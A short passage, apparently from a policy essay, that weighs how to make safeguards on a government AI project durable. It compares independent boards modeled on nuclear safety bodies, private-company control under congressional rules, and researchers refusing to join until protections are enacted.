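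Independent boards are vulnerable too. Hastings-Woodhouse models the project's board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, so Congress would have to give an AI board stronger powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members already make binding rules, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

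The same safeguards would be more secure if a private company were the single controller and the government remained independent of it. Congress could require the safeguards as a condition of operating, and the company couldn't repeal them on its own. In a government project, an official who wants to speed up development may also have the power to change the rules, which is one reason to share Forethought's doubt that internal checks would last.

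Researchers would have the best chance of getting strong safeguards before a merger or takeover, while the project still needed them to join and other labs were still hiring. They could refuse to join until Congress had passed the rules and the project had paid into the trust.
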